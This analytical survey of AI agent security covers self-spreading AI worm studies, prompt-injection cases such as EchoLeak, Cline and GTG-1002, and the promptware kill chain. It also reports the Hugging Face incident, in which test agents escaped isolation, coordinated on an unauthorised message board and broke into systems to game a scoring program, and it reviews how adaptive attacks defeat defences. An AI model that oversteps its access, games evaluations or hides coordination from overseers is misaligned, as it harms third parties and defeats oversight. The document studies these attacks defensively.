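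### A worm that decides how to attack each machine

An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of exploits and stops spreading once people patch the flaws it relies on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the June 2026 preprint from the University of Toronto and its partners, describes a worm that carries an AI agent instead. The agent examines each machine, chooses a way to attack it and tries something else if that fails.

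The worm uses a freely downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), so no AI company can cut off its access. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it can install another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as cameras, send their prompts to an infected machine that has a GPU.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, set up like a company's mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The preprint gives the share of machines with administrator access as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent; 73.8 per cent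 matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

The agent took control of a machine in 44 per cent of attempts. In about two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable technique but made mistakes in carrying it out. The worm overcame these failures because each copy could retry machines that other copies had failed to take over.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. During the run, the worm received public information about these flaws and used it to take full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore exploit a new flaw before most companies have installed the patch.

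These results come from easy conditions, since every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The average of 62 per cent shows that the agent could adapt to unfamiliar machines, but it does not predict how far the worm would spread through a defended company network.

The worm also relied on the researchers in two ways. The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers wrote tools for that step, and with those it succeeded 88 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, all the copies also used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers had provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

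The researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. Live Science reported that the work had not yet been peer-reviewed. David Lie, a professor at the same university who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call".

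The Toronto worm is a directed agent rather than a cognitive exploit. People built it to attack machines, so nobody had to deceive it, and it spread through conventional flaws regardless of what the model believed about its work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI worms that people release from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. In its experiments, the openly available model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different vulnerability at each hop. The paper adds that an agent acting on its own initiative would face further obstacles.

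### Small models on household devices

The Toronto worm needs a machine with a GPU somewhere on the network. In October 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could spread using only cheap household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company demonstrated separate parts of such a worm but not a complete one.

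One part was getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up a working AI server on eight of nine types of machine, though some were powerful, such as servers and a gaming computer. Notes from earlier attempts helped. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation of agents that could read them.

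The researchers also split a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

The last part of the test was to spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. With 744 billion parameters, it is too large to run on a television box, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. No other open model in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that stronger models can already replicate from end to end, but in this test GLM-5.2 installed a different model, not a copy of itself.

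Each simulated device also accepted connections without a password, so Anthropic calls its result an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At present, the models that can spread reliably are too big for the devices. Anthropic expects models of about 30 billion parameters to be both small enough and capable enough by the end of 2026. It bases this forecast on past improvement in general ability, which may not be a good guide to improvement at this task.

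Even then, the worm would copy itself slowly. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model from the television boxes would take Qwen 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at the fastest of these speeds would take about 6,300 agent-years. That total is roughly right, but the copies would work at the same time. If each made another every 28 hours without fail, the number of infected devices would grow from one to two million in 21 doublings, which would take less than four weeks.

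Owners and internet providers could keep up with the worm only if the slower estimate of its growth is right. When providers quarantined customers whose devices belonged to Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked machines, 92 per cent of the infections disappeared within 14 days, or about 17 per cent a day. Cleaning at that rate would eliminate a worm that doubles every 150 hours, which grows by about 12 per cent a day, but not one that doubles every 28 hours, which grows by about 81 per cent a day.

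The reward for an attacker looks small at present, since two million television boxes would have about as much AI computing power as 40 H100 data-centre processors. But Anthropic says agents may be much more willing than human attackers to make the effort, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).

Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the study unsurprising and consistent with similar work, but noted that nobody had independently verified it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), he says that people using AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI systems acting by themselves. According to the same article, critics in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect their market position. That accusation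 is a reason to check the results, though the study's limits already rule out the more alarming claims in headlines. As with the Toronto worm, people set up the attack, and it did not require deceiving a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents' isolation failed, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

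Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. If all 700 used the board, about 500 agents had access to the same discussion and did not join the attack.

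The first explanation was that the agents were trying to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do.

METR reached a somewhat different view, that the agents' main motive was to understand how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Under either explanation, the break-in was a means to a better score, and the agents had no apparent interest in harming Hugging Face.

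OpenAI restricted the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. The investigators could therefore say much more about the agents' behaviour during the attack than about how it developed. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

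None of these accounts describes anyone giving the agents a false story or telling them to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was not a cognitive exploit by the definition used here. OpenAI had directed the agents to exploit software in a test, and they also exploited systems outside the test. OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the agents pursued something other than what their developers intended.

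### A false belief with nobody behind it

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These agents did have a false belief, because Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulated environment with no internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

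GTG-1002's operators also told Claude that its work was only a test. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they did not believe what they wrote, though the effect on the model may have been much the same.

| Case | Who intended the break-in | False belief | Cognitive exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The human operators | Yes, from the operators | Yes, and also a jailbreak |
| Toronto worm and household-device study | The researchers, on test systems | Not needed | No |
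| Anthropic's three incidents | Nobody, as far as real systems were concerned | Yes, from a misunderstanding | No |
| Hugging Face | No person; the agents chose it in pursuit of a score | None reported | No |

### How an attack can spread without an attacker

AgentWorm's text had to include an instruction to pass itself on, because the agents it reached had no reason of their own to spread it. The agents in OpenAI's tests were all taking the same kind of test, so whatever one learned about the scoring program was useful to the others, and they could share it on the message board. Agents with a common goal and a shared channel can therefore spread what they learn without a copying instruction like the worm's.

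The published figures don't show how much the messages mattered. Some of the 700 agents may have joined because of what they read, while others might have tried something similar alone, since they had similar tasks and probably similar training. Telling the two apart would take a comparison group of agents with the same tasks and no board.

Tests elsewhere provide some evidence that agents can sway each other's decisions. SecurityWeek describes tests by Anthropic in which agents tended to disregard information that only they had in favour of an apparent group consensus, even when that information should have changed the outcome. An agent that alone had noticed a good reason not to attack could disregard it in the same way. But Anthropic's tests involved different agents and tasks, and about 500 agents at OpenAI stayed out, so the group's influence there was limited.

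The attack began in the reasoning layer, passed through messages to other agents and ended in their tools. It crossed as many layers as some of the injections described earlier. Checking outside content for hidden instructions would not have stopped it, because the idea came from the agents themselves rather than from a stranger's email or web page.

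## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares 12 of the attacks and incidents described so far. Each path begins with the layer where the attack or incident started. In the last column, "laboratory" means researchers used their own system. "Disclosed flaw" means researchers made the attack work on a product people use and told its maker. "Real" means it happened to people who had not agreed to it.

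| Case | Path through the layers | What the agent wrongly believed | Why nobody noticed at the time | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Input, reasoning, tools | Its user had asked for the task | "Act without asking" mode needs no approval | Another extension could have it read the user's mail | Disclosed flaw |
| EchoLeak | Input, reasoning, then the user's browser | A stranger's email was a valid office request | The answer left out the email, and the browser contacted only Microsoft | Leak of company data | Disclosed flaw |
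| Gemini invitation | Input, other agents, reasoning, tools | An event title was an instruction | Gemini acted in a later turn, after a "thanks" | Open window, video of the victim | Disclosed flaw |
| ServiceNow ticket | Input, reasoning, other agents, tools | A ticket's description was an order | The agents had an administrator's rights | Leak of a confidential ticket | Disclosed flaw, though ServiceNow calls the behaviour intended |
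| MINJA | Input, reasoning, memory | Patient A's data was now under patient B | The agent wrote the false record itself | Answers about the wrong patient | Laboratory |
| False error message | Input, other agents, reasoning, tools | The only way to read a file was to run it | The request came from a fellow agent | Attacker controls the computer | Laboratory |
| AgentWorm | Input or supply, reasoning, memory, tools, other agents | New rules were normal set-up | The text read like configuration advice | Agents run the attacker's payload and infect others | Laboratory |
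| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Input, reasoning, memory | A company was a trusted source | The button hid the prompt | Biased recommendations | Real attempts, effect unknown |
| Cline | Input, reasoning, tools, supply | A tool had failed and Claude needed a package | Installing packages is routine | Unauthorised release on users' computers | Real attack |
| Nx | Supply, reasoning, tools | The user wanted a search for secrets | The request came from the user's own computer | Theft of keys and files | Real attack |
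| GTG-1002 | Input, reasoning, tools | The break-ins were security tests | Each sub-agent saw only a small job | Intrusions at a handful of organisations | Real attack |
| Hugging Face | Reasoning, other agents, tools | None reported | The agents talked on an unauthorised message board | Break-in at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems | Real, but with no human attacker |

The last column shows how close each attack came to real victims, not how well it has been measured. AgentWorm was tested only in a laboratory, where 2,250 trials measured how often it succeeded. EchoLeak worked on a product that many companies use, but nobody has published a success rate for it. The GTG-1002 intrusions were real, but almost everything known about them comes from Anthropic. At Cline, the unauthorised release is certain, while how the attacker got the token is inferred.

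Baek and colleagues instead distinguish threats that researchers have described from threats that someone has tested on a working agent. The 22 studies they examined closely had all run an attack and released some material, such as code or prompts. Others can therefore inspect the methods, but that doesn't mean anyone has repeated the results. Ten of the 11 benchmarks and test environments they examined were connected with the same studies, so agreement between a study and a benchmark may not be independent confirmation.

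### False beliefs and ordinary security failures

In seven of the 12 cases, the agent was wrong about who was asking or what that person was entitled to ask for. It mistook an email, an event title or a ticket for a legitimate request, or criminals for security testers. In four more, it was wrong about some other fact, such as where a patient's data was. No account of the remaining case, Hugging Face, reports a false belief.

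In two of the factual lies, the issue title at Cline and the false error message, the attacker claims that something has broken and presents the harmful step as the way to continue the task.

In EchoLeak, the attacker's email included a request that Copilot not mention the email. Most of the other attacks didn't need such a request, because the harmful step looked like ordinary work or nobody was watching. The Cline attack was detected from outside the agent, when StepSecurity noticed that the new release lacked its usual signed record.

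Four of the five real cases also involved ordinary security failures, such as software flaws or stolen credentials, while the three laboratory attacks needed none. Attackers may find stolen tokens easier to use than false memories. An attack that used only false beliefs would also be less likely to come to light, because ordinary failures leave traces that investigators know how to look for. A dozen cases, chosen because someone had described them in detail, aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

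The attacks also differ in how often they have to fool a model. The Cline attacker had to do it only once, whereas AgentWorm has to do it again for every new agent it reaches. If each attempt succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, five in a row would succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

### The promptware kill chain

Security staff often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages from entry to damage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* adapts the idea to language models and applies it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from its case-by-case table.

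| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what its training or its operator forbids | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in stored data | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
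| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The harm itself | 36 |

In an ordinary intrusion, reconnaissance comes before entry. In these attacks it comes afterwards, because it is carried out through the injected prompt. Attackers can skip stages, such as reconnaissance when they already know the product. Brodt and colleagues treat evasion as part of the other stages, so the number of stages doesn't show how stealthy an attack was.

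The paper's abstract reports "at least twenty-one" cases that cover four or more stages, but its introduction reports "at least fifteen". Counting the rows gives 22, with seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026, which agrees with the paper's summary by period. The introduction's figure probably covers only the later period. No case covers more than five stages.

Even the count of 22 depends on some generous decisions. The paper defines privilege escalation as getting past a restriction, and adds that an attack doesn't need this stage if the model would carry out the request anyway. Yet it counts the stage as present in EchoLeak because Copilot mixed the stranger's email with company data, as it normally did. It does the same for two similar cases, GeminiJack and an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, based on automatic retrieval and an automatic tool call. Without those three,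 19 cases cover four or more stages.

ZombieAgent's planted memory made ChatGPT take new instructions from the attacker's emails. This looks like command and control as the paper defines it, but the table leaves that stage out for ZombieAgent. With it, ZombieAgent would be the only case with six stages.

### Why a list of demonstrations can't show a trend in real attacks

Brodt and colleagues report that the number of attacks with four or more stages rose from zero in 2023 to seven in 2024 and 15 in the last period. The total number of cases also rose, from three to 12 to 21. If the 22 longer attacks had been spread evenly over the 33 cases from 2024 onwards, the last period would have had 14, only one fewer than it did, so most of the growth since 2024 comes from having more cases. The difference from 2023 is larger, but that year had only three cases.

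Even a steeper rise would not show that criminals were doing more, because most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations and researchers publish what is new. Getting a chatbot to leak data through a poisoned web page was news in 2023. By 2025, a researcher had to show something more, such as persistence or spread, to get the same attention. Products had also gained memory, which an attack needs in order to persist.

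Publication dates also distort the data. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025, the month of Black Hat and DEF CON, two of the largest security conferences. Attackers have no reason to time their attacks to these conferences, and they rarely publish. The list excludes failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The listed cases show that each stage is possible. The clearest real loss among them, the Freysa case of November 2024, covered only three stages. Someone persuaded an AI agent to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency by methods such as posing as an administrator.

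The Cline attack came too late for the list, but it would probably score no higher. When an injected prompt gets an agent to run ordinary malware, Brodt and colleagues don't count the malware's later actions as further stages of promptware. An attack on the coding agent Devin scores three for this reason, although it ended with a remote-control program on the machine. The number of stages measures how much of the attack the prompt itself carries out, so an attack with a low score can still do the most damage.

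### Injected instructions on the live web

Identifying a trend in real attacks requires counting real attacks. Google tried something similar by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. Software first searched for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious text by its purpose and whether it belonged on its page, and people reviewed the results. This sorting was necessary because most matches came from articles that explain prompt injection.

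Most of the genuine injections were harmless or merely self-serving. Some were pranks, such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners asked assistants to include useful context when summarizing their pages, and others asked them to recommend the business or stay away from the site. One injection was meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

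Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and at least one looked like a website owner's experiment. Several sites had commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If each page were an independent event, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the rise only if there were at least about 90 malicious pages in the first month. Snapshots also vary in size. A search of three billion pages would find 50 per cent more injections than a search of two billion, even if the injections were equally common in both, and Google does not say whether it corrected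 for this.

The low sophistication is partly a result of the method, because a search for familiar phrases finds only the people who use them. EchoLeak's email never mentioned an AI, and the false bank details in the joinery firm's invoice contained no command, so neither would have matched. The archive also leaves out email, calendars, support tickets and most social media. Attackers could be using those routes heavily without affecting Google's figures.

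Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, has a more alarmed tone. It identifies 22 techniques for building and hiding injected prompts on live pages and concludes that attackers are now using them. Its main example is a page from December 2025 that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported injection of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of one fooling a deployed ad checker.

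Unit 42 ranks the attacks by what they were meant to do, because defenders can rarely tell whether an attempt worked. It therefore rates an attempted purchase as highly severe even if no agent ever read the page. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such pages.

The two accounts are compatible, since Google describes how crude most attempts are and Unit 42 describes the range of what people are trying. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections in its own search. But Google published no count of malicious pages, and none of these searches established how many injections had worked. A scan of web pages can't show that, because an injection succeeds inside the agent that reads the page.

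### The Layered Attack Surface Model

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts research papers instead of attacks, to find out which threats have been studied little. Its Layered Attack Surface Model has seven layers. The lower four are the language model (foundation) and its reasoning, memory and tools. The upper three are coordination between agents, the ecosystem of software and models that an agent depends on, and governance, which covers logging and accountability. Text from web pages and emails has no layer of its own and mostly falls under tools.

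Chu also sorts attacks by the time between planting and harm. Some do their damage in a single run of the model, some later in the same session, and some through memory in a later session. The slowest class, which includes gradual drift and triggers trained into a model, is not tied to sessions.

He placed 116 papers, the latest from April 2026, in this grid. Some belong in more than one cell, which makes 144 assignments.

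| | Fast (within one session) | Slow (later sessions, drift or hidden triggers) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower four layers | 76 | 30 | 106 |
| Upper three layers | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 105 | 39 | 144 |

Chu's main finding is that only nine of the 144 assignments (6.3 per cent) are for slow attacks on the upper layers. The upper layers account for 38 assignments and slow attacks for 39, so if the two were unrelated, about ten assignments would involve both (38 × 39 ÷ 144). The low count is therefore about what one would expect given that research neglects both the upper layers and slow attacks.

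Chu coded all the papers himself, and nobody else repeated the coding to check it. In doubtful cases he chose the lower layer and the faster class, which moves papers out of the corner he describes as empty. He also admitted 26 recent papers with few citations because they dealt with neglected areas, which works in the opposite direction. When he recoded the eight most doubtful papers, the count changed by at most two. The share stayed below 9 per cent under random changes to the coding, but this test can't detect a consistent bias in one reader's judgement.

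He also claims that this corner contains the most severe threats and that effort therefore goes where it matters least. No severity scores support the claim. One of his three examples, the corruption of long-term memory, belongs to the memory layer, which is outside this corner.

He also found that none of the ten security benchmarks he surveyed tested attacks that span several sessions. This finding is becoming outdated, because at least two newer benchmarks, *MemoryDojo* and *MemPoison*, test poisoned memory.

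### What the theorem proves

Chu also states a theorem, that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. Let *Xᵢ* stand for everything that a control at layer *i* can observe. The theorem covers only "pure" controls, whose alarms depend on *Xᵢ* and nothing else. An attack is localised at layer *j* if it leaves the probabilities of everything observable at every other layer exactly as they were. Then, for any layer *i* other than *j*:

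P(alarm at *i* | attack) = P(alarm at *i* | no attack)

The proof takes one step. The alarm depends only on *Xᵢ*, and the attack does not change how *Xᵢ* behaves, so the attack can't change how often the alarm goes off. This is correct, but it follows directly from the definition of "localised", and the theorem doesn't show that any real attack meets that definition.

The attacks in this section's first table leave signs at more than one layer. EchoLeak appeared as text in an email and later as a strange web address in an answer. Chu's example of a slow attack also leaves signs at several layers. In it, a customer sends a support agent a PDF with tiny text telling the agent to remember that one user's refunds need no checking, and six weeks later the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The instruction is visible in the file and then in memory, and its effect is visible in the payment.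 Chu says his theorem does not cover payloads that span layers.

He still concludes from it that, in the worst case, attackers can exploit any layer that has no control. That follows only if they can do harm without leaving the layer, and a false memory, for example, does no harm unless it affects an answer or an action.

A more general version of the theorem covers attacks that cross layers. Let *δᵢ* be the largest change that the attack makes to the probability of anything the control at layer *i* could observe. Then:

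|P(alarm at *i* | attack) − P(alarm at *i* | no attack)| ≤ *δᵢ*

For a localised attack, *δᵢ* is zero at every layer but one. An attack that crosses layers can raise *δᵢ* at each layer it passes, which gives defenders several chances to notice it. A stealthy attack keeps every *δᵢ* small. How small depends on both the layer and what the control records. At the joinery firm, a control that checked only the text of the invoice would find an ordinary statement about a bank account. One that also compared the text with an image of the page would detect that the statement was invisible.

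Several controls, like several agents, are harder to get past than one only if they don't all fail on the same attacks. Adding controls also increases false alarms. If three controls each wrongly stop 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, independently of one another, together they stop about 14 per cent.

Controls that share data can detect attacks better than separate ones. In the Gemini attack, a control with access to both turns could detect that the window opened soon after Gemini had read a stranger's text, and that the user had never asked to open it. Similarly, in Chu's refund case, neither session looks wrong until someone connects the payment to the file that arrived six weeks earlier.

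## Which defences stop an attack from spreading

An attack does harm only if the model accepts the attacker's text, the text changes what the agent does, the agent has permission for the harmful act, and nobody steps in before it happens. Defenders can stop the attack at any of these points, and stopping it early also prevents later effects, such as a false memory or a message to another agent. But the earliest defences depend on the judgement of a language model, which the attacker is trying to mislead.

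### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest way to make a model resist outside instructions is to write a better prompt. Spotlighting, for example, puts markers between trusted and outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. Developers can go further by training the model on many injections and rewarding it for ignoring them. A filter uses a second, usually smaller model to block text that looks like an attack, so the original model doesn't have to change.

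Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 of them, some designed to stop injections and others to stop jailbreaks. The researchers thought the earlier tests were too easy because most reused a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Their programs tailored attacks to each defence by proposing an attack, scoring the result and improving the text over many rounds. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

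| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the text the tools returned. The attackers got around this by adding a condition to their text, so that it had no effect when the agent was only summarising.

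One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented an extra administrative step as a prerequisite for the user's request, much as the issue title at Cline did. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the agent treats the extra step as part of fulfilling it. A text that got past a filter read like dull company policy, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine office mail. The one-paragraph warning against mind viruses worked better, but it had to catch only one kind of request.

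These rates apply to an attacker who keeps trying. The programs had plenty of computing power and used the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have, to guide their search. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and did not measure how much effort it takes to beat. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop careless attackers, and most of the injections Google found on the web were crude.

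### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed in image recognition. According to Nasr and colleagues, continuing to search for new attacks during training helped there. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar system, an attacking model that OpenAI trains through self-play and uses to make its other models more robust.

Retraining a model on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model; one found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After the model was retrained on the larger collection, new attacks still succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with up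 to 11 after retraining on the smaller one. A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the tools repeatedly rewording any trick that works, so that the model sees thousands of versions of a few ideas.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks. The training didn't seem to make the agent less useful. With no attack under way, it completed 64.95 per cent of its tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent before. If the test had 97 tasks, those figures would be 63 and 60 tasks.

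Filters can interfere much more with an agent's ordinary work. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only 16 per cent of its users' tasks, because PromptGuard discards the whole email or document that it flags, including the information the agent needed.

### What the newest models achieve

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Schneier gives results from the Gray Swan test that Anthropic used to compare Opus 5 with other models. The figures show how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

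| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

OpenAI wrote in July that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to measure further progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 per cent here shows how much the result depends on the test.

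Gray Swan has since started a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. These figures may not be directly comparable with those in the table, but they also show a wide gap between models. For a company that runs a weaker model, switching to a stronger one may be the most effective single defence.

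In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers don't choose their methods at random, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what they might try, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

The same model's resistance to attack can also vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February card for Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent. For the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports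 that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, the design that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested in teams, separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces this split to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The split alone keeps an attacker from adding a step to the plan, but the attacker can still get a different address into an existing step.

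CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan and checks these labels before each tool call. For example, the owner of the joinery firm might ask CaMeL to send a quotation to the customer who requested it by email that morning.

1. The planning model sees only this request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's emails, has the reading model find the customer's address, fetches the quotation and sends it to that address.
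2. The interpreter fetches the emails. One is from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's order book as well.
3. The reading model may believe the instruction, but it has no tools, and its answer can only fill the place that the program has reserved for an address. The program has no step that involves the order book, so the order book stays where it is.
4. The attacker's email may instead lead the reading model to return the attacker's address. The interpreter labels that address as coming from an outside email. It then finds that the quotation's permitted readers don't include this address, and it refuses to send the file or asks the owner first.

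The customer's real address also came from an outside email, so unless the firm has already listed the customer as a permitted reader, the owner gets the same question even when there is no attack. The firm could end the questions by letting anyone read its quotations, but then the attacker could get a quotation too. Somebody has to write rules like this for every tool, and the protection depends on how well they are written.

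*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. The loss of usefulness is likely to be greater on tasks that the planning model can't plan in advance, such as "Sort out whatever the landlord wants in this letter", where the steps depend on the letter's contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

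CaMeL also does little against false content that leads to no forbidden action. If it drafted a financial report from a document containing Måløy's invisible text, the reading model could still halve the figures. The figures would be correctly labelled as coming from that document, and the user asked for the draft to be saved. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that, in a team of CaMeL agents, outside text from one agent can reach another agent's planning model as a trusted request.

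Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from and where it is allowed to go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning that FIDES applies a fixed rule no matter how persuasive the text is.

### Limiting what one agent can combine

A company that buys an agent usually can't change how it plans, but it can often choose which accounts and tools to connect. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination that makes data theft possible. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, lists its three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one should prevent the theft.

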